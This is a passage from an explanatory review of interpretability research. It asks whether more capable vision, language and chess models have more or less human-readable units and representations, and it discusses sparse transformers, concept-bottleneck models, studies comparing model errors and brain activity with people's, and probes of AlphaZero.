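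Both dictionaries had the same design, however, and a different design might give a different ranking. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. They scored the features with OpenAI's prediction method, giving the language model captions of image patches instead of text excerpts. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, SigLIP scored highest of the three models with one kind of autoencoder and lowest with another. DINOv2 scored above the standard transformer with all three kinds, the opposite of their order in the human tests. The researchers compared this automatic score with human answers for only two features, so it is weak evidence about which model is more readable, but it does suggest that a ranking may change with the kind of autoencoder.

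### Training objective and size

Since ViT-B and the four foundation models are the same size, size can't explain the gap between them. Training probably does, but the foundation models differ from ViT-B in both training objectives and data. The gap appears whether or not the foundation models were trained on captions, so captions alone can't be the cause.

The team suggests that foundation models may perform so well partly because they have "superhuman" features, which are useful but make little sense to people. This idea would fit the final downward slope of Olah's curve, but the scores give it little support. CLIP is no more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-B, yet its features are harder to understand. DINOv3 is about as accurate as DINOv2 but has a much higher click score.

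A simpler explanation is locality. The team describes many foundation-model features as diffuse, mixing an object with its surroundings, which leaves people with no specific thing to identify. DINOv3 may score higher than DINOv2 because its training explicitly encourages local features.

The study provides much less evidence about size, since its only relevant comparison is between ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B, the larger model, had a higher click score and higher agreement, and its plausibility was about the same. This is slight evidence against the idea that larger models are harder to understand, but it comes from one pair of models, and ViT-B also had a dictionary twice as big. The team leaves open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist at larger sizes.

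The results also cover only each model's final activations. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people found middle-layer features harder to interpret than features from early or late layers. Some of the middle-layer features represented things like vanishing points or the space between two objects. A comparison of middle layers might rank the models differently.

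The best evidence about training comes from the workshop paper by Colin and colleagues, which compared the original DINOv2 with a copy that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. The two models are the same size, but the fine-tuned copy had a click score of 0.868, compared with 0.712 for the original. Its ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 77% compared with 84%.

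The fine-tuning used fine-grained similarity judgements, and the six models' scores on these judgements didn't predict their readability. But those scores ranged only from 83.5% to 87.8%, while fine-tuning raised DINOv2's from 86.8% to 95.5%. A comparison of the six models could easily have missed an effect of this kind.

The fine-tuned model's features were active in smaller areas and looked less visually rich. People may have understood them better partly because the features represent simpler things. The loss of detail could also explain the drop in accuracy.

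## Language models trained to have readable units

Developers trained most of the models discussed so far only to perform well, and researchers then tried to understand the units that emerged. Developers can also train for readability, as Anthropic did with its softmax linear units, but the share of readable neurons in those models dropped at the largest size. Two projects from 2026 constrain the model more strictly. One allows only a few neurons to be active at once, and the other ties part of the model to a list of named concepts. Only the second project measured readability at several sizes, and its developers report that readability improves with scale.

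### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose MLP layers compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in turns the incoming vector x into one value per neuron. After the ReLU, TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. If four neurons have the values 5, 3, 2 and 1, and K is 2, TopK outputs 5, 3, 0 and 0. V_out then adds the output vectors of the remaining neurons. Some sparse autoencoders work the same way, but here the sparse layer is part of the model itself. TopK removes weak activations, whereas softmax linear units only shrink them, so a later step can scale them back up.

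The researchers trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. There is one model for each combination of seven layer widths and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). The main sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer, at most eight of which are active on any token.

To score a model, GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from their top-activating examples. It then used each description in a detection test on 20 new excerpts, where guessing would score 0.5.

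| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192, with 8 active | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model predicts text as well as the dense model that scored 0.605, so its units aren't more readable simply because it has learned less. Its extra neurons can't explain the whole gap either, because the dense model of equal width scored only 0.667. All the models shared the same data, data order and random seed, so the two models of equal width differ only in the limit on active neurons, which makes this a much cleaner experiment than any comparison between published models.

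Making the dense models' layers 32 times wider raised the score by 0.10, or about 2.7 standard errors. This fits the idea that extra neurons reduce superposition, although Anthropic's ratings of ordinary models showed no such gain. Children's stories may contain few enough concepts for the wider layers to have about one neuron for each.

The test probably accounts for some of the sparse model's lead, because such automated scores favour units that are rarely active, and that model's average neuron is active on at most 0.1% of tokens. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. These concepts fit strong activations better than weak ones. One neuron responds most to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something beautiful – a rainbow". At a tenth of its peak activation, it responds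 to words such as "that" and "it", mostly in sentences without a surprise.

### What sparsity costs

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the prediction loss of all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the layer's width as a multiple of 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3% (8^0.015 ≈ 1.03). Making the layers 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times wider would cancel this increase.

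Because this penalty is modest, the researchers see a route to larger readable models. But a model with 64 active neurons is already sparse. The main sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the dense model it matches. Very wide layers also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons per layer and a K of 8, about 23% were almost never active.

More importantly, the formula predicts loss, not readability. Korznikov and colleagues reported a readability score for only one sparse model, so they can't show how readability changes with size. Even their widest model has only about 42 million parameters in its MLPs. They acknowledge that models this small lack abstract reasoning and world knowledge, the areas where unfamiliar concepts seem most likely to appear.

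Their model is also useful for checking other methods, because its sparse units are known in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the middle layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same limit on how many can be active. They then found the dictionary feature most similar to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Dictionary features can therefore be easy to describe without matching the units the model uses.

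The researchers then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192 neurons. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its measured association from about 150 sparse neurons, which often had unrelated meanings. This is good evidence that familiar concepts can end up in unreadable neurons when a network has to compress them.

### Sparse weights and compact circuits

A model can also be sparse in its weights, so that each neuron has few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task.

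The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable loss. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell severely, so the rest could not easily do the task alone. Because the models had comparable loss, weaker prediction doesn't explain the smaller circuits, but the comparison doesn't measure how much more compute the sparse models need for training.

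*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models. The paper's broader claim about a "large fraction" of all parameters also counts the zeros, which need no explanation. The number of nonzero weights that remain unexplained would be more useful for comparing models of different sizes.

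Design choices made for reasons other than readability may also affect it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, studied attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens. In the Pythia models, each head has its own keys and values, which determine what it looks up and what it copies. In the Qwen2.5 models, several heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads until a model lost 80% of its performance on a task.

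Stopping a model from continuing a repeated sequence required removing 22 attention heads from Pythia-1.4B and 28 from Pythia-6.9B, but only six each from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Stopping recall of facts that every model in a family knew took 135, 50 and 93 removals in the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest, but only one in each of the two larger Qwen models. Attention design was a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated the circuits were.

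Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so attention design may not be the cause. Sharing keys and values also creates bottlenecks almost by definition. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both recalling facts and tracking names are in the first layer, so they may do general processing that many tasks need. The study also concerns circuits rather than units, and although a circuit with one head is easy to locate, people may still be unable to say what the head represents.

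### Steerling's named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the strongest claim that readability improves with scale. They work at Guide Labs, which built the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B and devised the metrics it uses to judge the model.

To make a list of concepts, the researchers first had a language model tag 44 million short passages of text, then grouped about 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts. Each concept, such as "ranked-choice ballot counting", has a name and a description. A smaller model then labelled every passage in the training text with the concepts it contained.

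Steerling has ordinary transformer layers, which produce an activation vector h for each token. Before h reaches the output layer, a concept module splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, adds up the vectors of the known concepts, each weighted by how active the concept is. The second, u, does the same for roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels and which the model develops during training. The third, ε, is the remainder.

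The output layer is linear, so the score it gives to each possible word is the sum of separate contributions. If "goal" scores 10, for example, 6 might come from a football concept, 3 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder. Changing a concept's activation changes the score by a known amount.

Training rewards the model for predicting text and for activating concepts that match the labels. It also pushes the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss without duplicating them. The module randomly drops the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

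### Four metrics over a thousandfold range of compute

Guide Labs tracked four measures of readability:

- **Concept loss** measures how far the known concepts' activations differ from the labels on new passages. Lower is better.
- **Independence loss** measures linear overlap between the known and unknown parts. Lower is better.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of an output score that comes from known and unknown concepts and not from the remainder.
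- **Known concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match its name.

The researchers added the concept module to two kinds of model. Autoregressive models predict the next token, while diffusion models, including Steerling, fill in hidden tokens. They trained several sizes at each of four compute budgets and fitted each metric with

metric = e ± A × C^(−β)

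where C is the training compute and e is the value the metric approaches as compute grows. All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. The fits explained about 50% to 75% of the variation between models.

Fits that treated parameter count and training data separately explained 62% to 94% of the variation. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameter count, while alignment improved mainly with the amount of training text. This evidence is unusually useful because most studies vary the two together or vary only one.

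The researchers then used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling's results:

| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling's independence loss was better than predicted. That is true only of the prediction from compute alone. The other fit, which described the small models better, predicted a much lower loss than Steerling achieved. The predictions for contribution and alignment were more accurate.

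Scale alone didn't produce Steerling's results, however. After the main training run, the researchers trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a modified recipe, partly to repair its readability. They dropped the remainder more often and added a second independence penalty. Before these changes, independence loss was 1.907 and concept contribution was 0.851. Independence loss had risen sharply in the final third of the main run, and alignment had peaked near 4 before declining. The researchers blame the training schedules for the rise in independence loss and say their small tests didn't show the problem. Small models therefore may not reliably predict even Guide Labs' own metrics in larger ones.

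Steerling performs respectably for its training budget. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The researchers report that the concept module reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale, but their fits are less certain than this suggests. The fits imply that very large autoregressive models would eventually predict text better with the module than without it. This seems more likely to reflect the difficulty of extrapolating than a real benefit.

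### Whether the concepts become more readable

Models of every size used the same 33,732 concepts. The module for handling them held about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling. A larger model has more room to keep a fixed set of concepts apart, so its scores could improve even if its other concepts became harder to understand. The concept list also came from tags that a language model gave to existing text, so a concept that nobody has a name for would have to go into the unknown part or the remainder.

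The concepts still share space in Steerling. The module has about 320 million parameters and stores two numbers per known concept for each element of h. That limits h to about 320 million/(2 × 33,732) ≈ 4,700 elements, far fewer than the number of concepts. The module therefore can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, although Madsen and colleagues write that it avoids superposition by construction. Researchers can, however, read the directions from the module instead of searching for them.

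The concept loss of 0.002 sounds impressive, but almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. In a test of the labelling model, passages received about eight labels each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, p = 8/33,732 ≈ 0.00024, would have an average loss of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.002

The downward trend may still reflect better detection, but the final value doesn't show that Steerling detects concepts well.

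Guide Labs used human subjects to test the concepts in the labelled text, but not the model's units. The researchers listed the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts in the text. Nine people tried to name the concepts from these words, typically three people per concept, and judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses. In a second test, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones.

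This is decent evidence that many of the names make sense. But the words came from labelled passages, not from Steerling's activations, so the study can't show that a unit called "football" responds to football. People also didn't compare models of different sizes, so the claim that readability rises with scale is based only on automatic metrics.

### What a good readability score can hide

A model trained for readability can score well on a readability metric while much of its computation stays obscure. Steerling's concept contribution metric, for example, counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. Suppose labelled concepts contribute 1 point to a word's score, unlabelled concepts contribute 6 and the remainder contributes 1. Concept contribution is then (1 + 6)/8 = 0.875, almost exactly Steerling's value, even though only an eighth of the score comes from labelled concepts.

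The remainder also matters more than its small share suggests. Without it, concept contribution would be 1 by definition, but when the researchers tried removing it, capability suffered enough that they kept it. Because the remainder fills whatever gap the concepts leave, the three parts always add up to the original h when the model is in normal use. The module divides up a result that the transformer layers have already calculated. It can show that a football concept raised the score of "goal", but not how those layers came to activate the concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

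A named concept can also carry information that its name leaves out, a problem known as leakage. The researchers give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model could do this by making the concept slightly more active for one gender, while still activating it on every passage about sport. The concept's contribution to the output would be correct as a number, but its name would mislead readers. To discourage leakage, the researchers often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones early in training. They phased this out by the end of the second training stage, because no labels are available when people use the model. Independence loss wouldn't necessarily catch leakage, since it only compares the known part with the unknown part.

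This objection applies less to the Sparse Transformer, because its readable neurons perform the computation in every MLP layer, not just the last step before the output. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether small groups of these neurons could account for the model's predictions. They took 16 story openings with a predictable next word and set all the MLP neurons outside a chosen group to zero. For 15 of the 16, a group of 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the word's original probability, and the median group had 12 neurons.

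Three neurons were enough to make the model complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but in the reverse test, removing those three left about 90% of the word's probability intact. The model evidently had other ways to reach the same answer, so a person could understand all three neurons and still miss most of what supports the prediction. The attention layers, which have no limit on their activity, also kept working throughout.

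## Whether more capable models judge and err more like people

A network can represent familiar concepts in neurons that nobody can interpret, so studies of single units can't show whether more capable models represent the world less like people do. Researchers can test this more directly by giving people and models the same task, or by comparing a model's activations with people's judgements or brain activity.

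The results are mixed. Vision models trained on more data make errors that are more like people's on some kinds of image, and larger language models predict brain activity better. But a vision model's size has little to do with how well its similarity judgments match people's, and the most accurate image classifiers rely on different parts of a picture than people do.

### Three measures of likeness

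The first measure is the odd-one-out task that Colin's team used with vision transformers. Researchers give a model three images and calculate the cosine similarity between its activations for each pair. The image outside the most similar pair is the model's answer. If an owl and a parrot have a similarity of 0.7, and neither has a similarity above 0.3 with a ladder, the model's answer is the ladder.

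*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. A model's score is the share of trials in which its answer matches a person's. Guessing would score 33%, and the highest possible score is about 67% because people often disagree with each other.

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most images however they recognise them, so, as *Beyond accuracy* (2020) points out, their few errors are the most informative trials. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

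κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person classifies 90% of images correctly and a model 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, for an expected agreement of 0.74. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 82% of images, then

κ = (0.82 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they get exactly the same images wrong.

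The third measure compares the parts of an image that people and models rely on. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human data from ClickMe, an online game in which players reveal the parts of a photograph they think matter most for recognising the object. The researchers combined the players' choices into a map for each photograph, and made a similar map for a network by calculating how strongly each pixel affects its output. They correlated the two maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A raw correlation of 0.25 would count as about 38% alignment (0.25/0.66).

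### Errors on distorted images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, giving 85,120 answers in all. The models' training sets ranged from one million to about one billion images.

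The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 image sets. On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and training on more data improved both accuracy and similarity to human errors. On sketches, the answers of some models trained on very large datasets, such as CLIP, were closer to people's answers than to those of standard models. On the other 12 sets, a large gap in error consistency remained between models and people, and more accurate models did not narrow it.

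Those 12 are the sets on which models outperform people, which may be part of the reason. Two observers can only have a κ of 1 if they are equally accurate. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and a model on 98%. Even if the person also gets all of the model's errors wrong, the two agree on only 82% of images. The expected agreement is 0.788, so κ can't exceed

(0.82 − 0.788)/(1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.15

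A model that becomes more accurate than people will therefore tend to look less human on this measure, even if people also make all of its remaining mistakes. For a model that is still less accurate than people, getting closer to human accuracy raises the limit. This could account for some of the difference between the two groups of image sets, though it doesn't show how much.

More training data doesn't always make a model err more like people. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was more accurate overall than people on altered images, but its error consistency with people was low. CLIP learned from 400 million images, and its error consistency was much higher. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 with CLIP's objective, it did very badly on altered images, so the objective alone doesn't explain CLIP's success.

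Most models made errors similar to each other's, whatever their design. The team found evidence that models with different designs trained on the same images agree more than models with the same design trained on very different images. They suspect that models pick up the same shortcuts from the same data. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) likewise found that classifiers resembled each other more than they resembled people, even when their designs differed.

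Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, show a similar gap when reading charts. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared models' errors with people's on six chart-reading tests. Every model's pattern of errors matched people's much less closely than groups of people would be expected to match each other. OpenAI's GPT-4V came closest when invalid answers were counted, but Pix2Struct, which has only 0.3 billion parameters, wasn't always far behind.

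### Similarity depends more on training than on size

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relationship between a vision model's accuracy on ImageNet and its odd-one-out score. The correlation was 0.099, so accuracy accounts for about 1% of the variation in the score. Parameter count had no visible relationship with the score.

They also compared models that differ in only one respect, which is better evidence than a correlation across a mixed collection. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives had quite different scores, while different designs trained with the same objective had similar scores, even though some were much more accurate than others. Self-supervised models that learn both to match altered copies of a photograph and to tell different photographs apart agreed more with people than models that only learn to match the copies, but the first group classified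 ImageNet less accurately.

A low score could mean that a model lacks the concepts people use, or that it has them but gives them the wrong weight. A network might represent both "animal" and "green" but pair a frog with a leaf because it gives too much weight to colour. To test for the second possibility, the researchers used some of the human answers to learn a matrix that stretches and recombines each model's activations, then scored the result on images they had held back.

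Scores rose substantially. The best models, trained on captions or on a very large labelled collection, reached 60% to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. The caption models scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the team doubted that more data would close the remaining gap. The correlation between these scores and ImageNet accuracy was still only 0.222.

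The team also tested whether the models' activations could predict 45 dimensions that explain people's answers, such as whether something is an animal or a vehicle. For most models, a linear formula accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the most important dimensions. It did worse on less important ones, such as sports equipment and royal objects. Many familiar concepts are therefore present as directions in activation space, even in models whose similarity judgements differ from people's.

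Newer work on multimodal models also suggests that training matters. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) took 4.70 million human odd-one-out answers and turned the main reason behind each choice into a written explanation. Training on these explanations made models' similarity judgements more consistent with people's, and the models stayed competitive on standard tests. Adding images alone doesn't seem to have this effect. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), text-only models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons and multimodal models on only 52% to 57%, although the comparisons may not have been equally hard for the two groups.

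### Accurate classifiers look elsewhere

The clearest evidence of a widening gap between models and people comes from the image regions that classifiers rely on. Of the 84 networks Fel and colleagues tested, DenseNet-121 aligned best with people, at 38%, and networks more accurate than it were generally less aligned. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, was only 22% aligned. Less accurate networks weren't always better aligned, however. BagNet-33 classified 63% of images correctly and was also 22% aligned.

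People tended to pick out animals' faces and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings. All the scores were low. The average of all the ClickMe maps, a single blurry map centred on the middle of the picture, scored at least as well as half of the networks when it was used for every photograph. Some of the mismatch could come from the maps of pixel influence, which can be noisy even when a network uses a sensible part of the image.

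More accurate networks were less like people in two further tests that don't depend on ClickMe, whose players helped a network, rather than a person, recognise the object. In the first, the human maps came from a game with two human players. In the second, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal, and the researchers compared how people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible.

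The trade-off between capability and similarity to people can be avoided. Fel and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises a network for relying on different parts of an image from those people use. A vision transformer's alignment with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by about 4%. The rise in alignment is unsurprising, since the training rewarded it, but the gain in accuracy shows that a good classifier doesn't need cues that people don't use, even though ordinary training doesn't discourage them. The team also suspected that recent classifiers get some of their accuracy from shortcuts specific to ImageNet. If so, part of the apparent conflict between capability and human strategy may be limited to that benchmark.

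Newer models may have the same problem. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared people's descriptions of scenes with those from a decade of vision-language models. Only one type of error remained significant in the recent multimodal models, and it suggests that they sometimes base their descriptions on different regions of a scene than people do.

### Predicting brain activity

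Researchers can also compare a model with a brain. They show both the same text or images, fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activations, and test the formula on new material.

Larger language models are better at predicting people's brain activity. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports an improvement of up to about 15% over smaller models. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) compared 28 models and found that those that predict text better also predict brain activity better. Larger models generally did better within a family, but newer families such as Qwen beat the older OPT models.

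The improvement may not continue indefinitely. In a study of ten epilepsy patients who listened to a story with electrodes on their brains, it levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did worse than smaller ones. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give the formula more numbers to predict from. Compressing all the vectors to the same length preserved the larger models' advantage in that study, but made every model's predictions considerably worse.

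*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports how well image classifiers predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The predictions improved until classifiers reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then got worse as accuracy rose further.

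The team found a similar reversal across hundreds of classifiers from timm, the library that Zimmermann and colleagues also used. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

This looks like the second half of Olah's curve, but for fit to a monkey's brain instead of readability. It isn't clear that size causes the decline. Accuracy and the amount of training data predicted the fit among the less accurate classifiers, but no design choice, including the number of parameters, predicted it among the more accurate ones. The trend lines follow the best-fitting models at each level of accuracy, not the typical ones. Linsley and Serre also worked on the study of image regions, so the two strongest reports of divergence aren't fully independent.

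Some brain tests may be unable to detect a decline in how well models match the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different vision models had effectively equal scores on human brain scans. With a linear formula, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did. Once many models reach that level, the test can no longer rank them.

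### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. It suggests three reasons. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so general models have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. If human brains represent the same reality, larger models should also become more like people.

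To compare two models, the team found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model and measured the fraction that were the same. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. Using captioned pictures, the team found that better language models resembled vision models more closely, even though neither kind of model had been trained on the other's data.

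The overlap between language and vision models' neighbours reached only 0.16 out of 1. By chance, it would average k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared for each item and n is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that would be 0.01, so 0.16 would be well above chance, but most neighbours would still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

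In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size itself can inflate similarity scores. Measures that compare all the items at once pick up more accidental similarity when activation vectors are long compared with the number of items. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

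To correct for both, the team shuffled the items so that each picture had the wrong caption, repeated the comparison many times, and checked how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Most of the convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared. Models still shared more neighbours than they would by chance, but they didn't agree on how far apart those neighbours were.

This correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that adjusting for the search over layers can remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. There is better evidence that capable models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other.

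Even that evidence only concerns models, and the studies of errors show that models can resemble each other without resembling people. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They don't expect their argument to hold for systems built for a single narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts.

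### How all of these can be true

A hypothetical classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them. Its activations put boats near ships and far from dogs, so it does well on odd-one-out questions. They also contain enough information about boats to predict how a brain responds to them. But because the classifier relies on the water, it fails on a boat in a car park, which a person would recognise at once. Training it on more photographs of boats on land might correct those errors but leave it using water wherever water is visible.

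The studies also cover different models and different ranges of ability. The gains in predicting brain activity come from language models and the less accurate vision models. The declines come from accurate image classifiers, most of them trained to classify ImageNet photographs. None of these studies shows that adding parameters without changing the training makes a model less like people. The evidence for a widening gap between models and people is fairly good for the visual cues that standard classifiers use, but weak for models in general.

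### Human-like models with unreadable units

A model could match people on every one of these measures and still have neurons that nobody can read. The rotation that removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors in Bau and colleagues' experiment shows how. For activation vectors a and b and a rotation matrix R,

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

so all the similarities and nearest neighbours stay the same. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network also makes the same errors and relies on the same parts of each image. A linear formula for predicting brain activity can absorb the rotation too.

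A model's likeness to people and the readability of its neurons can therefore vary independently. This helps explain why the models that made more human-like decisions in the nine-model study didn't have clearer units. Even if models converge with one another, their units won't necessarily be readable. Huh and colleagues mention "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in several vision models, but models could also share a concept that people lack.

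The rotation argument is weaker for dictionary features, because an autoencoder can look for the same directions before and after a rotation. A model's similarity to people may matter more for these features, since Colin's study of six vision transformers found a tentative link between broad similarity judgements and readable features.

Even a strong link of this kind would mostly concern familiar concepts. The odd-one-out pictures show objects that people can easily name, and ClickMe players mark features they already know to look for. A model could agree with people about all 1,854 kinds of object and also have features for things nobody has a word for, as a chess program stronger than any human might. None of these tests would reveal those features.

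## Concepts in a chess program stronger than any human

Chess allows a test of the last part of Olah's curve, where models outperform people and the models' concepts become alien. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than the best human players by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. If it has human concepts, it can't have copied them from human examples or labels.

One group of researchers searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already have, and found many. A second group, with several of the same members, extracted concepts that players seem to lack and taught some of them to grandmasters. Neither group measured how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding.

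### Probing for human concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero's superhuman results come from the two parts together, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied only the network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

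"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. Many of its concepts come from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety, mobility and threats. The paper adds 116 more, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure.

For each concept, the team trained linear probes to predict its value from the network's activations. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probes on 30,000 others. They did this at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in a training run of a million steps. Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers, and a penalty pushed the probes to use only a few of them. For concepts with continuous values, the score was

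r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe)/(squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that predicts no better than guessing the average value scores 0. The positions and training method stayed the same, so any change in the score had to come from the network.

### What the network learned, and when

Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, when scores began to rise quickly. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was very low early in training but passed 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards by 64,000 steps. Scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave very similar results.

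The team also used six of Stockfish's scores to predict the network's expected result. Material, meaning the value of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 steps or later. By 128,000 steps, the network's implied piece values were close to the ones beginners learn.

Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly, and that the version trained for 64,000 steps beat the one trained for 32,000 mainly because it handled king safety better.

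A few concepts never became readable. For example, the probes did poorly at counting the pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the probes were penalised for using many activations, and pawns can be spread over much of the board. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept.

### Concepts that became harder to read

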